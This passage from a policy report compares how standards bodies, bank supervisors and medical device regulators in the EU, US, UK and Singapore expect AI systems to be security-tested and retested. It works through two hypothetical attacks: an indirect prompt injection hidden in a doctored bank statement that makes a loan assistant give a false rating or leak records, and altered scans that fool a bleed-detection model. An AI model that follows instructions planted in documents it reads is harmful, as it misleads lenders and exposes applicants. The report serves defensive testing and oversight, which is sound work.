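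EN 18286 entered into force as a harmonised standard about three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If prEN 18282 stays on schedule and also takes about three months from adoption to entry into force, it would enter into force around April 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have less than eight months before their duties start in December. AI standards have often been late, so providers would be unwise to rely on that timing.

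The draft defines "indirect prompt injection" as an attack that places instructions in data, such as documents, that an AI system later processes. The doctored bank statement fits this definition. The AI Act never mentions prompt injection, so the definition would remove a possible argument about whether the Act's cybersecurity requirements cover it.

Clause 11 of the draft covers verification and testing, with separate headings for adversarial testing, tests of resistance to data poisoning, confidentiality tests, and "composite and red-team testing". The timing of tests has its own heading, "Life cycle triggers". The draft also covers acceptance criteria, which a provider needs to decide whether a test result is good enough for release.

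The clause on adversarial testing also covers what the tester assumes an attacker knows, which can change the result considerably. A tester who has read the loan assistant's hidden instructions can write an injection that imitates them, while an ordinary applicant has to guess. If a tester succeeds in 8% of attempts after reading the instructions and 1% without reading them, both figures may be correct, but a report that gives only one is hard to interpret unless it also states the assumption.

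The draft lets a provider use another measure where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also acknowledges that no one can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it describes its aim as appropriate resilience. A provider could follow the finished standard and still suffer a successful attack.

The draft does not cover ordinary IT security, such as the security of the maker's login page and servers. It is meant to be used alongside the risk management standard, prEN 18228, whose consultation ended on the same day. In July, the drafts on bias and data quality had not reached public consultation. A maker that adopted EN 18286 in late 2026 would therefore have a harmonised procedure for organising its tests but no harmonised standard for judging the security results.

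### New tests after major updates: EN 304 223

ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications and related technology, has published a European standard on AI security. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. It follows a technical specification from April 2025, which ETSI (2025) described as 13 principles that expand into 72 more detailed ones.

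The standard covers a system's whole life, from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, who create a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure. The loan assistant's maker is a developer. The bank would be a system operator if it installed the assistant on its own servers, and the maker would probably be one if it offered the assistant as an online service.

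Principle 9 requires developers to put systems through a security assessment that includes testing before they release them. System operators must also test before deployment, with the developers' help. The standard recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system, so a bank's general penetration testing team might be a poor choice if its members have never attacked a language model.

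Principle 11 comes closest to a rule on retesting. Under it, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing and evaluation. It doesn't define "major". Replacing the language model would surely qualify, while correcting a spelling mistake on the upload page would not. A cautious developer would also count connecting the assistant to the customer database as major, because that might be the most dangerous change even though the model stays the same.

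During operation, Principle 12 relies mostly on monitoring. System operators keep logs and analyse them for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected changes in behaviour. The standard doesn't set a date for another attack test if there is no major update. A system that stayed the same for two years could therefore go that long without one, while attackers developed new techniques.

HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* gives a more demanding list of reasons to retest: new model versions, new tools and connections, major changes to safeguards, and new tasks for an AI agent. The advice is sensible, but HackerOne sells AI red teaming, and buyers shouldn't mistake its list for the text of the standard.

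ETSI TS 104 216, the companion specification to EN 304 223, explains how to evaluate AI systems against that standard, so assessors have more to work with than a list of principles. Following EN 304 223 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The "EN" in its name means only that it is a European standard, and the Commission's request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC.

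### AIUC-1 and the quarterly test

Private schemes can be more specific, because nobody has to adopt them and their owners don't need dozens of countries to agree. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. A San Francisco start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society.

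AIUC-1 sets a minimum frequency for testing, which the public standards leave to the company. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the company must undergo technical testing at least every quarter to keep it. The security tests include adversarial inputs and prompt injection. An outside party carries out the tests, and an accredited auditor examines the company's policies and controls. The first such auditor was Schellman, an American firm that also audits companies against ISO standards.

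For a bank, this is more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about whether somebody has attacked the assistant recently, but the bank still needs the test report. A quarterly schedule would cover only four of the maker's 12 releases a year unless the maker arranged extra tests. How much the certificate shows also depends on the number of attacks, the skill behind them and the threshold for passing. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks but makes certificates from different dates harder to compare.

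AIUC, which raised $15 million in a first funding round led by the investor Nat Friedman's fund, has mixed incentives because it sells insurance against failures of AI agents. It may have to pay for losses caused by a weak product it certifies, which gives it a financial reason to want demanding tests. It also has a reason to make certification attainable, because more certified companies mean more potential insurance customers. Companies pay for their own certification, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001, and benefit when a certificate shortens a customer's security review. ISO earns nothing from an individual certification decision.

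These interests mean that a buyer should look for evidence from outside the scheme, though they don't show that the tests are unreliable. Such evidence could include whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks than similar uncertified agents. The scheme is still young, but insurance claims could eventually provide this evidence if AIUC or its partners published them.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is a much older private rule with fixed testing intervals. It requires a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change, and external vulnerability scans at least every three months. Card companies enforce it through contracts with banks and merchants. PCI DSS protects card data and doesn't prescribe prompt injection tests, so it would do little for the loan assistant. But it shows that an industry can agree to require tests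 both at set intervals and after changes without waiting for a statute, provided that powerful customers insist.

### Standards and schemes compared

| Standard or scheme | Activity required | Trigger | Tester | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Monitoring, internal audit, management review and repeated risk assessment; no express adversarial test | Intervals that the organisation sets; significant changes for risk assessment | The organisation chooses; outside auditors check the management system | Risk register, measurements, audit reports, event logs and minutes |
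| EN 18286, in its October 2025 draft | Verification and validation against requirements that include cybersecurity | Before release, including minor modifications; afterwards at a frequency the provider sets | The provider or a supplier that it has evaluated | Test plans, limits for passing, results and follow-up |
| prEN 18282, in its May 2026 draft | Cybersecurity testing, with clauses on adversarial and red-team tests | Life cycle triggers; not yet a finished standard | No fixed interval or outside tester established by the draft's published outline | Documentation of threats, measures and tests |
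| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing before release, then monitoring | Release and major updates; no fixed date | Developers and system operators, preferably with independent testers | Security assessment, test findings and logs |
| AIUC-1 | Technical tests that include prompt injection, plus an audit of controls | At least every quarter; new certificate every 12 months | An outside tester and an accredited auditor | Test results and certificate |
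| PCI DSS | Penetration tests and vulnerability scans of systems that handle card data | Tests every 12 months and after significant changes; external scans every three months | Qualified testers independent of the system's operators; approved vendors for external scans | Test and scan reports, with proof of repairs |

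## What do financial supervisors expect?

Banks answer to supervisors who can inspect them before anything goes wrong. The loan assistant's maker will mostly deal with these supervisors through questions that its customers pass on. In the US, the main federal guidance on banks' models has excluded generative AI since April 2026, and the OCC's new guide for examiners bases the frequency of testing on the stakes but sets no interval. The EU and New York set intervals for computer systems in general, so a bank could meet them without anyone testing the assistant with a doctored bank statement.

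### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. Supervisors call the danger that a model is wrong or misused "model risk". In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk, usually known as SR 11-7. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on complex models without enough independent challenge. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, the closest thing in US banking to a general retesting schedule.

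On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13. A contract or product page that cites SR 11-7 as a current requirement is out of date.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no yearly minimum for model validation. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validating it if it restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

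Validation has two main parts under SR 26-2. The first is checking conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. For a credit model, that might mean asking whether it treats seasonal workers sensibly. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as which borrowers repaid. Ongoing monitoring then checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The bank decides how often to produce monitoring reports based on the kind of model, its importance, and the arrival of new data or methods.

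The same principles apply to products a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still understand the product's design and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep monitoring whether it is accurate and fit for purpose. If the vendor has customised the product, the bank should also document and evaluate the changes.

All of these activities are meant to catch unintentional errors. SR 26-2 has no provision on deliberate attacks, and outcomes analysis would be slow to detect them. If an applicant obtained a loan with a doctored statement, the loan might take a year or more to default, and the default would then look much like any other.

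The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It can also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

### Generative AI is out of scope

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

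The loan assistant's design determines how much of it falls outside the guidance. If the language model reads the documents and assigns the rating itself, the exclusion covers the most important part. If the language model only copies the applicant's income and debts into a form, and a statistical formula calculates the rating, SR 26-2 covers the formula but not the language model. A hidden instruction could still make the language model enter a false income, and the formula would work correctly but use the false figure. A careful validator might catch the problem, since the guidance describes a critical assessment of input data as part of testing.

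Either way, a bank that replaces a traditional credit model with a generative one goes from having detailed guidance to having very little, even though the new system is open to an attack that the old one was not. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, considers red teaming necessary to find such weaknesses.

A bank still has to manage the assistant despite the exclusion. The same footnote says that the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The bank therefore has to decide for itself whether to test the assistant by attacking it, and how often.

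### What federal examiners can still enforce

Even for models within its scope, the guidance has limited force. The Federal Reserve says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". This reflects regulations that the agencies adopted in 2021, under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 11-7 already had the same formal status in its last years, and banks still followed it.

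Congress's audit office concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, but this did not make it enforceable against banks. The Act defines "rule" broadly to determine which documents agencies must send to Congress. American Banker's article therefore overstates the point when it argues from the audit office's conclusion that SR 11-7 was more than guidance.

Supervisors may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk", according to a footnote to the sentence about criticism. For generative AI, they could use the same general power without mentioning model risk.

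That power may have become harder to use. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice as one that departs from prudent operation and either has materially harmed a bank's financial condition, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A final rule followed, and Compliance Alliance's list of tools for bank staff, *Bank Risk Management and Audit*, includes a summary of it dated 22 September 2026.

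If the final rule keeps the proposed test, a missing red-team exercise will rarely meet it. If 40 people used doctored statements to get loans of $20,000 each and none of them repaid, a bank with $40 billion in assets would lose $800,000, or 0.002% of its assets. A missing exercise would be more likely to meet the test if the assistant could start payments or expose millions of customers' records. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks.

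The agencies' information security guidelines, which date from 2001 and implement a federal privacy statute, impose a more specific duty. They require a bank to test the key controls of its information security programme regularly, at a frequency based on its own risk assessment. People independent of those who run the programme must carry out or review the tests. If a bank falls short, its regulator can demand a plan to correct the problem. Because the guidelines protect customer information, an examiner has good reason to ask whether an injection could make the assistant disclose other applicants' records. They give an examiner much less reason to ask about an injection that only improves one applicant's rating.

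The agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers adds that a bank can monitor a supplier periodically or continuously, depending on the risk. It also suggests that the bank negotiate a contractual right to audit the supplier. Neither document specifies how often to test AI or which techniques to use.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a guide to how its examiners should review banks' use of AI. Its Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the federal government's new name for AI.

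The framework partly fills the gap the agencies left in April. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 covers other systems, and lists credit decisions first among the uses it has in mind. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank may do under the framework's 16 components. The last column of the table below applies the most relevant components to the loan assistant.

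| Component | What it covers | A question an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | Documenting, before deployment and after a material change, what the system may do and which data it may reach | Has the bank updated the document since it connected the assistant to the customer database? |
| Cybersecurity | Access, data and model integrity, secure development, monitoring and incident response; an agent's tools and permissions can count as places to attack | Could an instruction in a bank statement make the assistant send an email? |
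| Performance monitoring | Metrics and thresholds that reflect the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and its rate of change | Who receives an alert when ratings shift after an update? |
| Testing | Range, rigour, frequency and independence that may depend on how much is at stake | Who last attacked the current version, and how? |
| Third-party and vendor risk | Part of a group of components that provide evidence that controls still work | What has the maker shown the bank about its latest release? |
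| Operational resilience | For riskier uses, testing how the bank would detect, contain and recover from a failure | How quickly could the bank switch the assistant off and process loans without it? |

The performance monitoring component covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A few manipulated ratings would barely change an average, so a bank that took this component seriously would have to look for them specifically, either by searching the logs or by submitting doctored documents itself.

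Examiners are to judge a system by what could happen if it fails and how much it can do unsupervised, not by how advanced it is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent authorised to start transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By this standard, an assistant that writes summaries for loan officers needs lighter testing than one that approves loans by itself, even if both use the same language model.

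The OCC's component on model risk management lets banks adapt their checks to systems that give varying answers or rely on models that a third party continuously updates. The OCC thus recognises that a model may change without notice, but lets each bank decide how to respond.

The OCC says its supervisory framework for examiners creates no expectations for banks. Banks do not have to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC attached much the same disclaimer to a cybersecurity guide for examiners in 2023 (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

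Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding. A bank that knows an examiner may ask about testing will want evidence to show, and will probably ask its suppliers for it. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout, so an examiner who found no attack tests would have to cite some other rule to explain why that is a problem.

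### State examiners and routine questions

The OCC supervises only some US banks. In September, the CSBS (2026), the association of state bank supervisors, released an AI resource for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank financial firms. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and puts the states' share at about 79% of US banks. Most of these are small, and banks in the federal system hold 67% of all US bank assets (OCC, *2026 Cybersecurity Report*, 2026). A maker that sells to many community banks is therefore more likely to face the states' questions, while one with a few very large customers is more likely to face the OCC's.

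US regulators were already asking banks how they use, limit and monitor advanced AI models before these documents appeared, Schroeder reports. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

A third set of questions may come from the Treasury. In February 2026, it issued a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, one of six planned resources on AI for banks (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that the Treasury's 230 control objectives will become an examination checklist, and that examiners will ask who owns each control and request test evidence. The law firm wrote this before the OCC and the states published their own guides, so examiners are less likely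 to work through all 230. The prediction that they will request evidence is more plausible, because both the OCC's framework and the states' questions point examiners towards documents.

The loan assistant's maker could also be examined directly. The OCC, often together with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, examines certain services that outside companies provide to banks. The Bank Service Company Act is one source of its authority to do so. Examiners concentrate on suppliers that many banks depend on, so a small maker with three customers is unlikely to be examined.

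### Are banks left guessing?

When the agencies excluded generative AI in April, they announced that a request for information on how banks use it would follow "in the near future". In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned and said the answers may inform future supervisory expectations. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December, so banks have had no formal opportunity to tell the three agencies together what they would find useful.

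Critics accept that SR 11-7 suited language models badly. American Banker's article concedes that applying it rigidly was slowing thoughtful use of the technology, and objects only that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Examiners will still ask what testing and monitoring the bank does and who challenges the results, and the bank has to guess which answers are good enough. A second American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks are among attackers' favourite targets and remain responsible for the risks even if regulators don't address them.

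The bank may also have to pay if it guesses wrong. Vendor contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, according to the first article, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the assistant costs a bank $200,000 a year and an injection leads to a $5 million claim, the supplier might owe only $200,000 and the bank's general liability insurer nothing.

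Regulators argue that AI is changing too fast for fixed rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that this pace calls for adaptable guidance, the ABA Banking Journal reported. She also wants lighter oversight for low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed the April guidance because it left room for responsible innovation.

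The regulators are right not to prescribe methods, given the pace of change. A list of approved attacks from 2024 would be of little use now, and an annual review is too infrequent for a product that changes every month. But the agencies could still have stated the result they wanted. For example, they could have asked banks to obtain fresh evidence of resistance to attack after each material change, in proportion to what the system can do. That requirement would still apply when attackers changed their methods.

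The November framework addresses part of the criticism, at least for national banks, because they can now read the topics their examiners may raise. But they still can't tell from those topics whether a test in January is enough for a system that changed in June. Larger banks have the resources to test more than necessary, but a community bank with two security staff is more likely to accept whatever the supplier offers, so the supplier in effect decides how much testing is done.

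### Cybersecurity rules with fixed intervals

Other financial rules do set dates, because they cover information technology in general. They apply to the loan assistant as they would to any other computer system.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. As adopted, it requires them to run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems and applications that support critical or important functions. The testers can be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. If a bank lends mainly to consumers and uses the assistant on every application, the assistant very likely supports such a function.

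DORA never mentions prompt injection, and the bank chooses from a list of tests that includes vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. A scan of the server that runs the assistant might formally satisfy the yearly duty. The stronger reading is that a test is "appropriate" only if it addresses the ways the system is likely to fail, and following hidden instructions is an obvious one for software that reads strangers' documents. BaFin, the German supervisor, supports at least the first step of that argument in its non-binding guidance of December 2025 on applying DORA's risk management rules to AI systems.

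Supervisors also select larger or more important firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, though the supervisor can change the interval. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to target the firm and how they work. A red team then imitates their attacks on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while most of the staff don't know about the test. The largest eurozone banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must hire outside testers.

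This is the most realistic test that any of these rules requires, but it may never involve the assistant. The red team pursues a goal, such as moving money or stealing customer data, by whichever route looks most promising. If a fake email to an employee works on the second day, the team doesn't need to doctor a bank statement. The bank would learn a lot about its overall defences but perhaps nothing about prompt injection, unless it made sure that one of the scenarios started with a loan application.

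If the assistant supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the bank's contract with the assistant's maker to oblige the maker to take part in threat-led tests and cooperate fully. Separate tests for each of 20 bank customers would disrupt a supplier's work, so DORA allows several financial firms to share one test of a common supplier under certain conditions.

Part 500 of New York's financial services regulations, as amended in 2023, requires firms to conduct penetration tests of their information systems at least once a year, from both inside and outside the network. Firms must also run automated vulnerability scans at a frequency based on their risk assessments, and again promptly after any material change to their systems. Each April, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign either a certificate that the firm materially complied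 during the previous year or an admission that it did not.

Part 500 covers firms that operate under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. It generally does not cover national banks, because they hold federal charters, and some of the smallest firms are exempt from its testing section. In an October 2024 letter, New York's Department of Financial Services explained how the existing rule applies to AI. The department added no new requirements, but it told firms to include their own and their suppliers' use of AI in the risk assessment, which determines how often they scan their systems.

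The required scope of the annual test depends on the rule's definition of penetration testing, which refers to defeating a system's security features by attempting to penetrate "databases or controls". An injection that extracts other applicants' records from a database easily fits this definition. An injection that only changes a rating fits less well, though a firm could reasonably treat the assistant's resistance to hidden instructions as a control. A vulnerability scanner would not help detect either injection, because it looks for known software flaws rather than text that a language model might follow as instructions.

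Non-bank lenders elsewhere in the US fall under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months, unless the lender has effective continuous monitoring of its information systems. The monitoring has to detect, on an ongoing basis, changes that may create vulnerabilities. A lender can't claim the exception by attacking its loan assistant every night, even if the testing is sold as "continuous", because that wouldn't detect changes to its payroll software or its network.

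All three rules leave most of the assistant's monthly releases without a mandatory penetration test.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain has kept a model risk standard that can cover language models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since 17 May 2024. It is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative inputs or outputs, whereas SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates". A loan assistant that turns documents into a written assessment fairly clearly fits the British definition.

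Banks covered by SS1/23 are expected to have independent staff validate their models, monitor performance, and revalidate the models periodically, with more frequent checks for the most important ones. Like its American counterpart, the statement mainly covers model accuracy. A British supervisor therefore has a clear basis for asking when someone last re-examined the assistant, but a weaker one for insisting that the re-examination include an attack. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI.

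Singapore has gone further towards AI-specific guidance. In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published an information paper on good practice in managing AI models, based on a review of selected banks. In November 2025, it proposed formal guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI and AI agents, with sections on evaluation and testing, third-party risks, monitoring and change management. It proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the final version, so a bank should check which version applies before writing the guidelines into a supplier's contract.

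The authority's general technology guidelines, in force since 2021, are more specific. They call for penetration testing of systems that are directly accessible from the internet at least once a year or whenever those systems undergo major changes. A web page where loan applicants upload their bank statements is such a system. The tester could upload a few doctored statements during the annual test at little extra cost, but the guidelines don't include this, so the bank would have to ask for it.

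## What do medical device regulators expect?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends that makers test the security of their products at regular intervals after release, and gives once a year as an example. A federal statute requires makers of connected devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. Neither the recommendation nor the statute expressly requires anyone to test the AI model itself by attacking it. EU device law sets dates for safety reports on products in use but no date for a security test.

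Device regulators have supervised products after sale for decades because tests before sale miss rare faults. If a device fails in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that no failure will occur in a trial of 300 patients. US manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices since 1984, and in 2016 the FDA published guidance on managing cybersecurity after sale.

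Injury reports work best for faults that people notice. Suppose a company sells AI software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. If an attacker on the hospital's network alters a scan and the software misses the bleed, the staff may assume it was an ordinary error, so someone has to look for this weakness deliberately.

### Section 524B

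Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software that the maker installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port is enough to meet the internet condition, even if the maker never meant the device to go online. The scan software receives images over a hospital network, so it qualifies.

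A maker applying for permission to sell a device must submit a plan to "monitor, identify, and address", within a reasonable time, vulnerabilities that emerge after sale. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure, which sets out how the maker will handle and publish flaws found by outsiders or its own staff. The maker must also list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

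Those processes include patching known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that the maker can justify, and patching critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible if they could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA notes that an internet-connected thermometer may pose less risk than a surgical robot, but that attackers could use the thermometer to reach other devices on the same network.

The statute doesn't mention penetration tests, but the FDA recommends that the plan include periodic security testing. The FDA reads the plan before deciding whether the maker may sell the device, so a maker that leaves testing out should expect questions, even if it argues that it will learn of vulnerabilities from researchers, suppliers and public databases.

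The section took effect in March 2023. It applies to devices already on the market at that time only if the maker changes them enough to need a new submission. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so some will continue to use devices whose makers never had to submit a plan.

### What the FDA recommends testing

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor revision that aligns the text with new quality management rules. Those rules took effect a day earlier and make the international standard ISO 13485 part of US law.

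The guidance recommends several kinds of test before sale, including scans for known vulnerabilities, code analysis, fuzz testing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed data) and penetration testing. A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the work, the maker should send the FDA the firm's original report and explain any decision to leave a finding unfixed.

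The testers can be the maker's own employees if they are independent enough of the developers, though the FDA says some cases may need an outside firm. The maker may also have to give the name, version and settings of any testing software. For automated tests, a summary with only "no critical findings" would omit most of what the reviewer needs.

After release, the maker should repeat security testing "at regular intervals commensurate with the risk (e.g., annually)". This is a recommendation, so a maker may choose another interval if it can still satisfy the law. But it gives reviewers and hospital buyers a benchmark that NIST's AI guidance lacks.

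The guidance is less helpful on which attacks to test. Its testing section lists malformed and unexpected inputs but no attack specific to AI. A tester could send the scan software a thousand corrupted files, confirm that it never crashes, and report success. But the test would not show whether a normal-looking scan with a few altered pixels makes the model miss a bleed.

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft lists data poisoning, model theft and model evasion, in which someone alters an input to deceive the model. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* says the draft covers risk throughout a product's life, including after sale.

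The FDA planned to finalise the draft in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, but had put it on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents, according to a table from the consultancy Emergo by UL (2025). Makers should check the FDA's website before describing the text as final. Even the final version would be a recommendation.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A device maker normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, because makers often want to retrain a model as they collect more data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve such changes in advance.

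Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first predetermined change control plan to 2020, before Congress expressly authorised such plans in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). This guidance explains when a change still needs a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

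The process, as the FDA set it out in the December 2024 version, works like this:

1. The maker describes a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether software or people will carry them out.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.
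4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. For each update, the maker follows the protocol. If the update passes, the maker records the results and releases it without asking again.
6. If the update fails and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.

If a maker departs from the plan, the device it sells can be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize products or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

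### A model update, with and without a security test

Suppose the maker of the scan software is authorised to retrain its model once a year on images from new scanners. The maker keeps a separate test set of 500 scans with bleeding and 1,500 without. It also has 200 scans with bleeding that a tester has altered to fool the software, but the plan sets no limit for those. The numbers are invented.

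| Measure | Current version | Limit in the plan | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found in 500 ordinary scans | 460 (92%) | At least 460 | 470 (94%) |
| False alarms in 1,500 scans without bleeding | 150 (10%) | No more than 150 | 135 (9%) |
| Bleeds missed in 200 altered scans | 10 (5%) | None set | 30 (15%) |

The retrained model finds more bleeds and raises fewer false alarms, so it passes. It is also three times as easy to fool with altered scans, but nothing in the plan stops its release. The maker's quality system still requires the maker to manage that risk, but the maker will know about it only if someone runs the test and notices the result. The update would have failed if the plan had allowed no more than ten misses on the altered scans.

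The FDA expects the protocol's performance tests to confirm that an update preserves the specifications it wasn't meant to change. The protocol's four parts don't include a separate security test, but if resistance to altered scans is one of the device's specifications, the plan should include a test of it. A maker has good reason to write such a specification if altered scans are a realistic threat to its device.

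A security test written into the plan goes out of date because attacks change faster than the maker can revise the plan. A fixed set of 200 altered scans would soon become a regression test, of little use for finding weaknesses to new techniques. The maker could keep the fixed set as the pass-or-fail test and try new attacks separately, since extra testing doesn't change the device and needs no permission.

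When an update does need a new submission, the FDA recommends different security documentation depending on whether the change affects cybersecurity. As the example shows, makers need to test whether retraining affects cybersecurity, rather than assume it doesn't because the passwords, network connections and code are the same.

### Generative AI and monitoring in use

These plans suit changes the maker controls. But a device built on another company's language model could change when the supplier updates the model, and so could the loan assistant. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so regulators still have time to decide how to handle this.

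On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI-enabled medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's ideas for monitoring devices after sale, which include repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to a supplier's model, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

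Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies the gap that repeated benchmarks could fill. The current quality rules require new verification after release when a device's design changes, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. She also doubts that the FDA will readily accept the trade, because its device centre has been reluctant to do so in practice, even though earlier guidance allowed it.

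Lenz describes periodic benchmarks as reusable tests that measure performance at one point in time. They could therefore catch an unannounced model update but would be weaker against attackers. A chatbot that answers the same 1,000 medical questions correctly every quarter could still follow a new kind of instruction hidden in a patient's referral letter.

The paper creates no duties. The FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Covington notes that the FDA followed its first AI discussion paper, in 2019, with an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later, so formal rules on generative devices may be a long way off.

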